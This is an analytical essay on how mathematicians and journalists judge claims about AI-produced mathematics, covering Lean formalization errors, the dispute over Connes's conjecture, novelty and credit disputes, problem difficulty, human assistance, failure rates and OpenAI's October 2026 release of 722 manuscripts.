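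With 50 questions, each error in the answer key lowers a perfect model's score by two percentage points, so three such errors would have turned 49 into 46 and made the model look four times as likely to fail. The experts were competent, but they were doing long calculations by hand on unpublished problems with nobody to check them, and the model's answers turned out to be a good check. Reviewing the questions on which the expert and the model disagreed is an obvious remedy, though it cannot catch a question on which both made the same mistake.

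### Is it the problem people meant?

Buzzard gives an example of how a formal statement can misstate a theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Somebody writing this in Lean might naturally say that a, b and c are natural numbers. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

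A mistake that makes a statement false is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove the statement and the failure would alert the author. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is worse, since an AI system may prove it in minutes and somebody may announce the result. Forum participants met this problem with Erdős problem 728, whose original wording allowed trivial answers. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！* (梦晨, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including false statements, theorems with no content and unreliable axioms. All of this material had passed Lean's checks.

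To catch such errors, an expert must know what the field means by the problem and be able to read Lean. This is easy when the statement is short, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib before anyone can state it in Lean. The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in a library written by AI, and Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked those for the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He says the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. This argument has some force, because a mistake in the list would probably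 have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove.

The Riemann hypothesis was therefore an unusually favourable case, because the problem was famous, its statement took two lines, and its definition was in Mathlib before the proof existed. In the discussion that Rute began, Timothy Chow made the general point that it is much easier to agree on what would count as proving a well-known conjecture than to confirm that a lemma in somebody's preprint matches its Lean version. Even this case needs some clarification, since news reports often called the result a proof of the *generalized* Riemann hypothesis, which here means the version for one family of functions, Dirichlet L-functions, according to Sutherland's page.

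Lean code may also prove less than the paper it comes with. Buzzard estimates that of the 290 OpenAI results in October that had Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a newspaper could easily turn "the paper comes with Lean code" into "Lean has checked the paper".

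A written proof can differ from its formal version even when both reach the same theorem. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not match the written proof. The theorem is still proved in such a case, but anyone who hopes to learn from the written argument has to check it separately.

### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

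On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Alain Connes made in the early 1980s. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that you can combine and undo. From any group G, mathematicians can build a much larger object called its von Neumann algebra, written L(G). Very different groups sometimes produce the same algebra. Connes conjectured that this never happens to groups that satisfy two conditions:

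- ICC: every element g except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements hgh⁻¹ for all h in the group.
- Property (T): the group is rigid in a certain technical sense, which limits how it can act on spaces.

To disprove the conjecture, you need two different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra. OpenAI published its example with 37,000 lines of Lean.

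The next day J. L. Nielsen, whom QbitAI places at a centre for topological physics in Kansas, posted a paper arguing that one of OpenAI's groups met neither condition. After tracing the Lean code line by line, Nielsen argued that the lemmas meant to establish ICC dealt with a transformed version of the group, and that the original group contained a central element other than the identity. Such an element commutes with everything, so its only conjugate is itself, and a group that contains one cannot be ICC. If Nielsen had read the construction correctly, this alone would rule out the example.

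Nielsen also wrote the objections in Lean. According to the abstract, which the user theHigherGeometer (2026) was still sharing on a mathematicians' social network in mid-September, they compile "with zero errors and zero sorry" (in Lean, "sorry" marks a missing step) and the conjecture remains open. So both sides had Lean proofs that appeared to contradict each other. Unless Lean is inconsistent, the two sets of code must have been about different groups or used different definitions. More checking by computer could not reveal which side had described the intended objects, so somebody who understood both von Neumann algebras and Lean had to read the definitions.

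Shuoxing Zhou had meanwhile found another counterexample with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. *ICC property (T) groups without W∗-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) keeps most of the construction fixed and changes only how one part of the group acts on another. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Lean checked selected parts of the proof, Zhou checked all of it, and another mathematician read it carefully. If Zhou is right, Connes's conjecture is false whether or not OpenAI's groups are counterexamples, and Nielsen was wrong to say that it remains open.

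These sources do not establish whether Nielsen found a real flaw in OpenAI's example. Zhou describes OpenAI's groups as ICC with property (T), contrary to Nielsen's claim, and explains that they differ because one contains elements of order four (elements that first give the identity after four repetitions) and the other does not. MathWorld's encyclopaedia entry *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* also credits OpenAI with the disproof. But neither is a line-by-line reply to Nielsen, and Zhou's example could be sound even if OpenAI's were not.

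The balance of evidence is against it, however, partly because of how Nielsen explained why Lean had accepted the proof. Nielsen offered three possibilities: the code might define property (T) wrongly, it might establish the property for only part of the group, or it might contain a different group from the one in OpenAI's explanatory document. Only a wrong definition would seriously undermine the disproof. Lean would normally reject a proof that a whole group has the property if it covered only part of the group, and if the code contained a different group, it would still disprove the conjecture. Nielsen does not seem to have shown that the definition was wrong, and admitted not having independently checked whether the other group was ICC.

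QbitAI nevertheless ran a headline on 4 August saying that a mathematician had thrown out OpenAI's result within 24 hours. In the article itself, QbitAI was more careful and admitted that ordinary people could not follow the argument. A journalist in that position could have asked one of the few specialists in von Neumann algebras, or waited a few weeks.

### Is it new?

A single old paper is enough to show that a result is not new, but failing to find one proves little. The search requires wide reading and a long memory, and often knowing the people who work on the problem, because some relevant work is unpublished. Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, so it can't help determine whether the theorem is new.

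In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, whose website had listed the problems as open, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" meant only that he personally did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

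The solutions were correct and answered the right questions, but they were other people's work. Finding them was still useful, since a forgotten paper can be very hard to track down when its author used different terminology, and Bloom could now update his site. He was ideally placed to make the correction because he had written the label that Weil misread. The following May he co-authored the paper in which mathematicians vouched for OpenAI's unit distance result, so his criticism didn't reflect simple hostility to AI.

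In biology, novelty can be harder to judge, because a hypothesis can be new to the literature even though another laboratory has known it for years. In February 2025 Google announced its "AI co-scientist", a system based on its Gemini model that proposes research hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had tested it on a question his team had already answered but not published. The question was how certain pieces of DNA turn up in so many species of bacteria. They spread between bacteria by packing themselves into virus-like shells, but a shell needs a tail to get into a new cell, and these pieces of DNA cannot make tails.

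Penadés's team had found that they take tails from many different viruses. After two days, the AI co-scientist ranked this explanation first among its suggestions. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not. The BBC reported that AI had cracked in two days a problem that had taken scientists years.

In March, New Scientist reported that the system had received more help than this suggested. The material available to it included a 2023 paper by Penadés's team on how these pieces of DNA steal virus tails. At the time, the team believed that the theft happened only inside a cell the virus had infected. They later learned that the shells could also pick up loose tails outside the cell, which explained how they reached other species. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published, but in different pieces,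 which the system had put together.

This makes the achievement smaller. It still wasn't trivial, because the experts themselves had taken a while to see past their own assumption. Comparing the AI co-scientist's two days with the researchers' years was unfair, since the researchers spent most of their time on experiments that showed the answer was right, and the AI did no experiments. Penadés did say that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years of work. Judging the novelty of the AI's suggestion required knowing what was in the 2023 paper, and few people outside his field had any reason to know that.

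A dispute in September 2026 concerned unpublished research. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team, and that the team had shared this work with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) adds that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the agents' search more than Anthropic suggested.

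Anthropic's reply, reported in The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), was that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. If so, the two groups may have found the same thing independently, as Zhou and OpenAI did with Connes's conjecture. Mestre knows the field well enough to recognize the finding, but has an obvious interest in Copenhagen getting the credit, and Anthropic has an interest in Claude having led the discovery. As of early October nobody knew what the enzyme system does, so its importance was also uncertain. Dated files in Copenhagen could show who found it first, but only Anthropic's records could show what its agents had seen and how much people had steered them.

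## Judging the system

A correct, new proof shows that a system solved one problem once. To judge the system's capabilities, an expert also has to know how hard the problem was, how much people helped, how often the system failed, and whether the ability carries over to other work. Mathematicians can say a lot about how hard a problem was, but they usually depend on the company that built the system for the rest.

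### How hard was the problem?

Terence Tao published the best-known warnings about judging the problems' difficulty in January 2026, around the time GPT-5.2 Pro solved Erdős problem 728. They appeared in a wiki that tracks AI work on the Erdős problems and in his Mastodon posts. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, he wrote that the problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that nobody had ever seriously studied many of the easier ones. If an AI solves a problem that has been open for 50 years, it is more likely that hardly anyone had tried it than that it had "resisted all human efforts" for that long. He added that literature searches were often incomplete, and that nobody should infer a success rate from the successes because people rarely report failures.

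Tao also saw a trade-off between how much the AI contributed and how difficult or novel the solution was. He described four kinds of solution, which run from the most AI involvement to the least:

- AI works alone and finds a short proof that largely follows a standard technique.
- AI improves an existing solution, for example by turning a partial solution into a full one.
- People and AI work together on a moderately complicated and novel solution, and the AI supplies important calculations or steps.
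- People write a difficult research paper by mostly traditional means and use AI for code, references or pictures.

An AI solved problem 728 on its own, but a small change to an earlier argument by Carl Pomerance gives a similar result, so the solution fits the pattern. Tao thought the pattern was partly a selection effect, because running an AI unattended on hundreds of obscure problems is cheap and such problems often have simple solutions. He estimated that the tools of the time could solve only one to two per cent of the open Erdős problems with minimal human help, or around ten.

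The caution that the problems vary enormously in difficulty still holds, but a lack of human effort can't explain the results of the following months. OpenAI's October release, for instance, included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, has worked towards a proof for as long as he has known her. The same release solved several problems in percolation theory, which studies how connections spread through random networks. In *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, Häggström (2026) recalls working hard on those problems in the 1990s and early 2000s, without success.

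Tao's estimate of one to two per cent was about the tools of January and is also out of date, as he presumably expected. Epoch AI's list of solutions now covers 25% of the problems in its Erdős benchmark, although people may have found some of those solutions. The best AI system solved only 3% on its own, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* warns that having to write the answer in Lean makes the task harder, so 3% may be too low.

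The trade-off between AI involvement and difficulty has shifted to much harder problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. But the trade-off may still exist among the hardest problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November seems to have required the expertise of the mathematician guiding the model, unlike other recent AI results.

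### Difficulty for people and difficulty for machines

Experts usually judge a problem's difficulty by how much trouble it has given people. The same problem may be much easier or harder for a machine, because people and machines have different limitations.

School competitions are a simple example. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* says the problems in several such contests require only moderate knowledge but a lot of diligence. The time limit severely constrains students, who have to recognize the right approach quickly and then get through a long calculation. It constrains a model much less, because the model calculates fast and never gets tired.

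Some things that specialists find easy have been hard for models. Emily Riehl, a category theorist at Johns Hopkins University, described one in *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, an August 2025 opinion article in Scientific American. Every model she asked treated idempotents (operations that have the same effect whether you do them once or twice) as if they behave the same way in weak infinite-dimensional categories as in ordinary ones, which experts in her field know is false. At about that time, other models were getting gold-medal scores on problems that would defeat most adults.

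When a system solves an open problem, it helps to ask why people had failed to solve it, because the reason affects what the solution is evidence of. Perhaps nobody had tried, or everyone was trying to prove something false, or the solution needed techniques from two fields whose specialists never meet. Roman Sauer, for example, has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. He found that OpenAI's model had used this trick, along with two papers that developed it, to solve two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". He described his reaction in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first thoughts about the October release. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative. They are certainly evidence that the model can recognize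 where a known technique applies, which is a large part of what mathematicians do, but they are weaker evidence that it can invent a new one.

In other cases, most experts had expected the wrong answer. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007 whether a quantum computer with access to a suitable classical oracle (a black box that answers questions instantly) could efficiently carry out any operation on its quantum bits. OpenAI's model proved that it can, which Aaronson says is the opposite of what most people in the field expected. The unit distance conjecture in May was a similar case. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in the October release, or 21%. This is evidence against the idea that AI has mainly been good at finding counterexamples to things people believed.

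The most celebrated result of that release shows how much the importance of a theorem can differ from the originality of its proof. The zeros that matter for the Riemann hypothesis all have a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis says that this real part is always exactly 1/2. Before October, nobody had proved that any strip of fixed width along the edge of that region was free of zeros. OpenAI's model proved the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. By symmetry there are none below 1/8 either, so the proof excludes a quarter of the region. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

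The 199-page paper proves a new sieve (a technique for counting primes), but describes its contribution as only making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues therefore summarize its originality as "nothing much", with a question mark. Kontorovich could still be right about the medal even if the proof contains no great new idea, because the Fields Medal rewards achievement.

Perhaps a few famous problems also happened to suit AI systems, and everyone heard about those. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that this was a reasonable question about earlier results, but he thinks the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance as the result to watch for. This is a good argument, since naming a problem in advance prevents this kind of selection, as a benchmark does. But a single problem, on which a gifted mathematician worked alongside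 the model, can't establish how well AI does on hard problems in general.

### How much did people help?

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The answers were soon public, but the conditions under which the models had produced them were much less clear. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said the organization could not validate the methods, including how much computing power the companies had used, whether people had been involved, and whether anybody could reproduce the results.

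Riehl objected that comparing the models' scores with the students' was not entirely fair. Models often use a "best-of-n" strategy, generating several solutions, grading them and submitting the best. She compared this to letting several students work independently and then hand in only their best answer. Tao similarly pointed out that what an AI can do depends on how you test it, since extra time, extra tries and the right to choose which answer to submit would also raise a student's score.

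Extra tries can greatly raise the chance of solving a problem. Suppose each of the six students in a national team has a 20% chance of solving a problem. The chance that all six fail is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so the team has a 74% chance of finding at least one correct solution. This assumes that the students' failures are independent and that they can tell which solution is correct. If they all make the same mistake, as Riehl's chatbots did about idempotents, extra tries do not help.

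Google said it had given its model more thinking time, a set of good solutions to earlier problems, and general hints on how to approach Olympiad questions. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes this and replies that Olympiad contestants get vastly more specialized preparation. That seems right, but students who train for years still sit the exam without their notes, so it is difficult to say what a fair comparison would be.

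The conditions clearly mattered, because models already on sale did far worse. In a parallel contest run by the website MathArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and three others produced no completely correct solutions. Perhaps the companies' unreleased models were much better, or perhaps they just had more time and more tries, but no one could tell which from the scores alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that OpenAI described its system as a general reasoning model not tailored to the Olympiad. Outsiders had to take the company's word for this, but if it was true, the result was better evidence about other tasks than a specialized system's would have been.

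In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten research results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says that the model found the arguments, that people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and that the model then wrote formal proofs (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). A badly written paper from this process might therefore reflect on the model, the human editors, or both.

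Saying that a result came from "a single prompt" does not show how much a human helped either, because a prompt can be one sentence or several pages of an expert's suggestions. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October results. Leech and colleagues note that the same ten come with summaries of the model's reasoning, and that OpenAI says it did not use its standard procedure for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. They infer that the model used far more computing power than usual on that problem, but OpenAI's remark could also mean that people helped more.

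In the Riemann case, Levent Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies that the gap was smaller earlier. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, gave more credit to Alpöge. A mathematician who read the full record of their conversations could say who proposed which ideas. It would be even more informative to give Claude the problem again without Alpöge's messages and see how far it got.

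### How often did the system fail?

Suppose a company announces that its model has solved ten open problems. The success rate is 50% if the company gave the model 20 problems, but 1% if it gave the model 1,000. The ten proofs are the same in both cases, so even an expert mathematician can't tell from them how many problems the model attempted.

The claim that the model *can* solve open problems is true either way, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to use it. A mathematician with a similar problem would have an even chance of getting a solution from the first model and almost none from the second. Failures also take time to identify if each one is a plausible but wrong proof. You would expect to read one wrong proof for every correct one at a success rate of 50%, and 99 at a success rate of 1%. Formal proofs remove most of this work, which is one reason Lean has made low success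 rates more tolerable.

Something like this example may have happened in August. OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried in order to get its ten results. In early September theHigherGeometer passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500, for a success rate of 2%, and remarked that this was "a lot less shiny" than the announcement. OpenAI had also said that the tokens (the units of text for which AI companies charge) needed to find the ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or $200 per solution. If the rumour is true and each failed attempt also cost $200, the total was $100,000, or $10,000 per solution. That is 50 times the figure OpenAI gave, though still cheap for a major open problem.

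When Epoch AI launched its benchmark, it similarly complained that the most impressive results had come from inside the AI companies, which had disclosed little about how they got them. Epoch AI published its own code, list of problems and budget.

### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

In April 2026 Tao told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians would soon be able to "solve thousands of problems at once and start doing statistical studies". Six months later OpenAI more or less did this. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). So about 9% of the problems led to a result that OpenAI chose to publish.

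By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems given to the model.

The results also depend on one another, so errors can spread. OpenAI's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers (whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions) relies on two other new results from the same release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how the company withdrew one manuscript because of a sign error and two more because they used the construction that the error invalidated. Another 14 manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues say is normal in research mathematics.

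Even with these qualifications, the numbers show that a reader who saw only the manuscripts would have badly overestimated the model's reliability, because it failed to produce a publishable result on roughly nine problems out of ten. The successes were also far too numerous and varied to be flukes. They cover most broad areas of mathematics, which is strong evidence that the earlier successes did not depend on some peculiarity of Erdős problems.

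However, a mathematician can't tell from the 9% figure how likely the model is to solve some other problem. With 4,000 problems, the statistical uncertainty is about one percentage point either way, but that margin applies only to problems like those on OpenAI's list. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, complained that the company had not explained how it selected them. If it left out problems that looked hopeless, the rate on all open problems would be lower. If it concentrated on the most famous problems, the rate on ordinary ones could be higher.

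For the same reason, it makes little sense to compare the figure with success rates on other lists. Leech and colleagues contrast it with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the difference doesn't mean the model had become five times worse. In June the best model solved six out of ten problems in the second round of the First Proof challenge. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Castelvecchi (2026) reported this as a win for the humans. With only ten problems, 60% is a very rough estimate, and the true rate for problems of that kind could easily be 30% or 85%. OpenAI's figure is precise, but outsiders know little about the population of problems it describes, whereas they chose the First Proof problems themselves.

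The model might also have solved more than 9% of the problems with a longer run or a second try at those it failed on. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A score of 9% would be very low on a school exam, but it isn't low for open problems. No mathematician has ever spent three hours on each of 4,000 open problems, but one who did would probably be delighted to solve a single major one.

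### Does the ability carry over?

The day after the release, Marcus argued that outsiders could infer almost nothing about the model's general ability. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), he said the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can) or a clever use of Lean and artificially generated training data, "with no generality whatsoever" outside fields where a computer can check the answers. He complained that OpenAI had not described the procedure, the system's design, its training or its failure rate.

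Marcus was wrong about the failure rate. OpenAI announced that it was publishing statistics on the number of problems attempted, and 372 out of about 4,000 gives a reasonable first estimate. He did warn readers that he had written the post in a great hurry before a flight. His complaint about training was fair, though, and it matters more here. A model's success in mathematics is weak evidence that it will be good at law or biology if the company trained it specifically on formal proofs, and much stronger evidence if the success came from a general improvement in reasoning. Mathematicians cannot tell which is true by reading all 722 manuscripts.

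Yudkowsky's view of the Riemann proof the following month was closer to Marcus's than one might expect. He wrote that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Both men therefore think that checkable answers are what matters. Marcus considers the need for them a potentially severe limitation, while Yudkowsky is alarmed because the testable tasks include improving AI itself.

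You can test whether an ability carries over by trying the system on other work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did extremely well on unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, but those calculations are very mathematical and have definite answers. To distinguish Marcus's two possibilities, you would want tasks without a definite answer, and a mathematician has no special advantage in judging most of those.

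Aaronson was far more impressed than Marcus, and called 6 October "one of the biggest days in mathematical history". They do not really contradict each other, because Aaronson was writing about what the results mean for mathematics and Marcus about what they show about the system. Aaronson also admitted that almost nobody had understood any of the proofs yet. He quoted messages from Moshkovitz, who found the Unique Games paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. The proof uses a strange new code that she called "alien craziness", though she also thought there was a lot to learn from it.

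Experts can resolve some of this uncertainty by reading published proofs, without OpenAI's help. Human experts had worked through the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks, and one called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Experts can tell from a proof itself whether it contains a new idea, so the company can't withhold the answer once it has published the paper.

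Other disagreements were about values. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", and that OpenAI had ignored an advisory group's request not to test advanced problems on internal models. Aaronson replied that anyone may solve mathematical problems, even a hated corporation, and imagined the English mathematician G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Srinivasa Ramanujan who had asked him to prove all those identities. Neither position depends on how capable the model is, though if anything the release would harm mathematicians more if the model is as good as it looks.

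One way to distinguish the two kinds of disagreement is to imagine that OpenAI published all its records. Marcus would then know whether it had trained the model mainly on formal proofs and might change his mind about the model's generality, but the Association would presumably object just as strongly.

Wilton both asked factual questions and criticised OpenAI's conduct. He wanted to know how the company had chosen the problems and how often the model had failed, which its records could answer. He also saw open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries, and thought that OpenAI was washing away the structures of their community for its own financial interests. He said that he cared about more than a dozen of the problems and that it would take months to check the proofs. A journalist who quoted only his criticism of OpenAI might give the misleading impression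 that he doubted the results.

Tao was mainly concerned about the release's effects on people. According to EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026), he said it had disrupted some junior researchers' projects and warned that mathematicians might stop sharing the problems they hope to work on. The warning is a prediction that should be checkable in a few years. His comments don't assess the model, though readers who know him as a judge of AI milestones could mistake them for an assessment.

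### Overrating and belittling

Experts can overstate a milestone as well as understate it. Häggström wrote that each of the 722 papers solved "a famous and high-prestige open problem", and that the release was arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics. The second claim is a matter of opinion, but the first is false. There were 372 problems, and by OpenAI's account it had fully solved only 63% of them. Häggström is a mathematician who knows the percolation problems very well, but he cannot have read 722 papers in a day and seems to have assumed that the rest were like the ones he knew.

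Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, found almost all the field's major open problems on the list, including one that Wu had tried many times to solve with ChatGPT. Wu told Proofs and Prompts that other people were playing down the importance of the problems AI had solved in their own areas. Outsiders can't easily assess such claims, because only specialists know which problems are important. These specialists may also be biased, since AI had just solved some of the problems in their areas.

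In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) had already complained about a "neverending shell game" of this kind. A sceptic says that of course AI can do what it did last week, that nobody ever denied it, and that the time to worry will be when AI does the next thing. Once AI does the next thing, the sceptic repeats the argument.

Experts whose own fields are under threat are often the only people who know enough to judge, so it is better to consider how their interests might bias them than to ignore them. Wu and Moshkovitz had good reason to wish that the problems they cared about were still open, or that the solutions were trivial. When people in that position say that the results are important, their testimony is stronger evidence than the same words from an OpenAI employee. Sauer's praise should count for slightly less, because the solutions he called deeply creative used his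 own trick.

A dismissive expert can also be right. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the solved problems among the 500 most important in mathematics, on a list that AI models ranked. More than 280 others did not make the list, and some of those may well be minor. A journalist could look up what the expert wrote about the problem before October 2026. If the expert's own survey article from 2020 calls it one of the central questions of the field, the expert can't credibly say that it was never important.

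## How a few experts reach the public and policymakers

Most newspaper readers get an expert's view from a sentence or two in a news report, and few will look up the expert's old survey articles. The expert's words may have been relayed several times before they reach the reader. A company shows a result to scientists it has chosen, and their comments appear with the announcement. Reporters on deadline quote those comments or call the same few people, and other outlets copy the quotations. Officials presumably read the same coverage.

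The company also decides when this process starts. OpenAI timed its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than half a century, to coincide with the full public release of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*.

### The nine mathematicians and the unit distance proof

The unit distance result of May 2026 shows the early steps unusually well, because several of the mathematicians OpenAI consulted have described how they heard about it. OpenAI staff gave the problem to an internal model about two weeks before the announcement and then privately asked several mathematicians to verify the proof, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, published the day after the announcement. Nine of them wrote the companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof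 of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues), which contains a shortened proof and a personal essay by each author.

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto writes that two OpenAI employees, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, asked him to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory. Tim Gowers heard about it on a Zoom call with Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, and all nine authors received an email the next morning. In Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*, Will Sawin of Princeton says his email came on a Friday night or Saturday morning. He spent the whole weekend thinking about it and then wrote his own paper improving the result. It is unclear from these accounts how OpenAI chose the nine.

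The terms are also unclear. Scientific American reported that the mathematicians wrote their comments without OpenAI's direct involvement. Their acknowledgements list research grants and fellowships, with no mention of payment from OpenAI or of a confidentiality agreement, so a reader cannot tell whether there was either. (Whether experts chosen by a company can be independent of it is a separate question.)

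OpenAI also decided what the experts saw. According to Scientific American, no outsider had seen the model's original output, only an edited version of its train of thought, shortened but still more than 75,000 words long. People at OpenAI had also used the company's Codex tool to improve the explanation of the proof. The editing doesn't cast doubt on the proof, which the mathematicians could check line by line, but it does affect what they could say about the model. Arul Shankar, for instance, found it noteworthy that most of the model's thoughts were attempts to find a counterexample, and took this as a sign of good intuition. If OpenAI cut many failed attempts to prove the conjecture, that proportion would be misleading.

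Some of the nine knew much more about the problem than others. Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood had never come across it, and Litt knew little of its history. But they are number theorists and the proof is mostly number theory, so they were well suited to check it. Noga Alon and Thomas Bloom were better placed to say how much it mattered, because Alon had heard Erdős mention the problem in several lectures and Bloom runs the Erdős problems website. Jacob Tsimerman, also at Toronto, had briefly tried to find a counterexample and failed.

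Gowers began his essay by saying that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail, so he wrote about AI instead. On the Zoom call, he had misheard Bubeck and thought that the model had *proved* the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians, and was relieved the next day to learn that the model had found a counterexample. He thought a proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky. He added that he was not saying this had happened.

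He then tried to make the relief precise. He suggested measuring the difficulty of a proof using the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits to write down, an expert without them could try all 2ᵏ possibilities, so the measure would be something like 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof with the hints. Ten more bits of hints make the search about a thousand times longer. For the unit distance proof, the hints might begin with "look for a counterexample" and "generalize the best known construction". Sawin suggested a third, about using number systems of increasing complexity. Gowers guessed, in what he called wild speculation, that the full list was fairly short, and a good deal shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a closely related problem of Erdős's. His analysis is one of the more careful attempts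 to say what the result showed about AI, but it is almost impossible to quote in a news report.

### What happened to their remarks

OpenAI quoted several of the essays in its announcement. It used Gowers's phrase "a milestone in AI mathematics", Shankar's remark about original ideas, and a passage in which Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof has taught us something about discrete geometry. The quotation ends just before Bloom suggests that some specialists will be a little disappointed, because the proof introduces no powerful new geometric tools. But "moderated" is itself a caveat, and the announcement linked to the whole paper.

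The announcement also argued that the same abilities would be useful in biology, physics, engineering and medicine. That was OpenAI's own claim, and the mathematicians had written about mathematics, but a reader of a short article might well assume that they had vouched for all of it. A TechCrunch story excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* presented the companion paper as a sign that OpenAI had not repeated its mistake of the previous October, when Bloom rejected its claim to have solved ten Erdős problems. The excerpt then repeated the company's claims about biology and medicine. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* moved from Shankar and Tsimerman to the same "larger takeaway" in a few lines.

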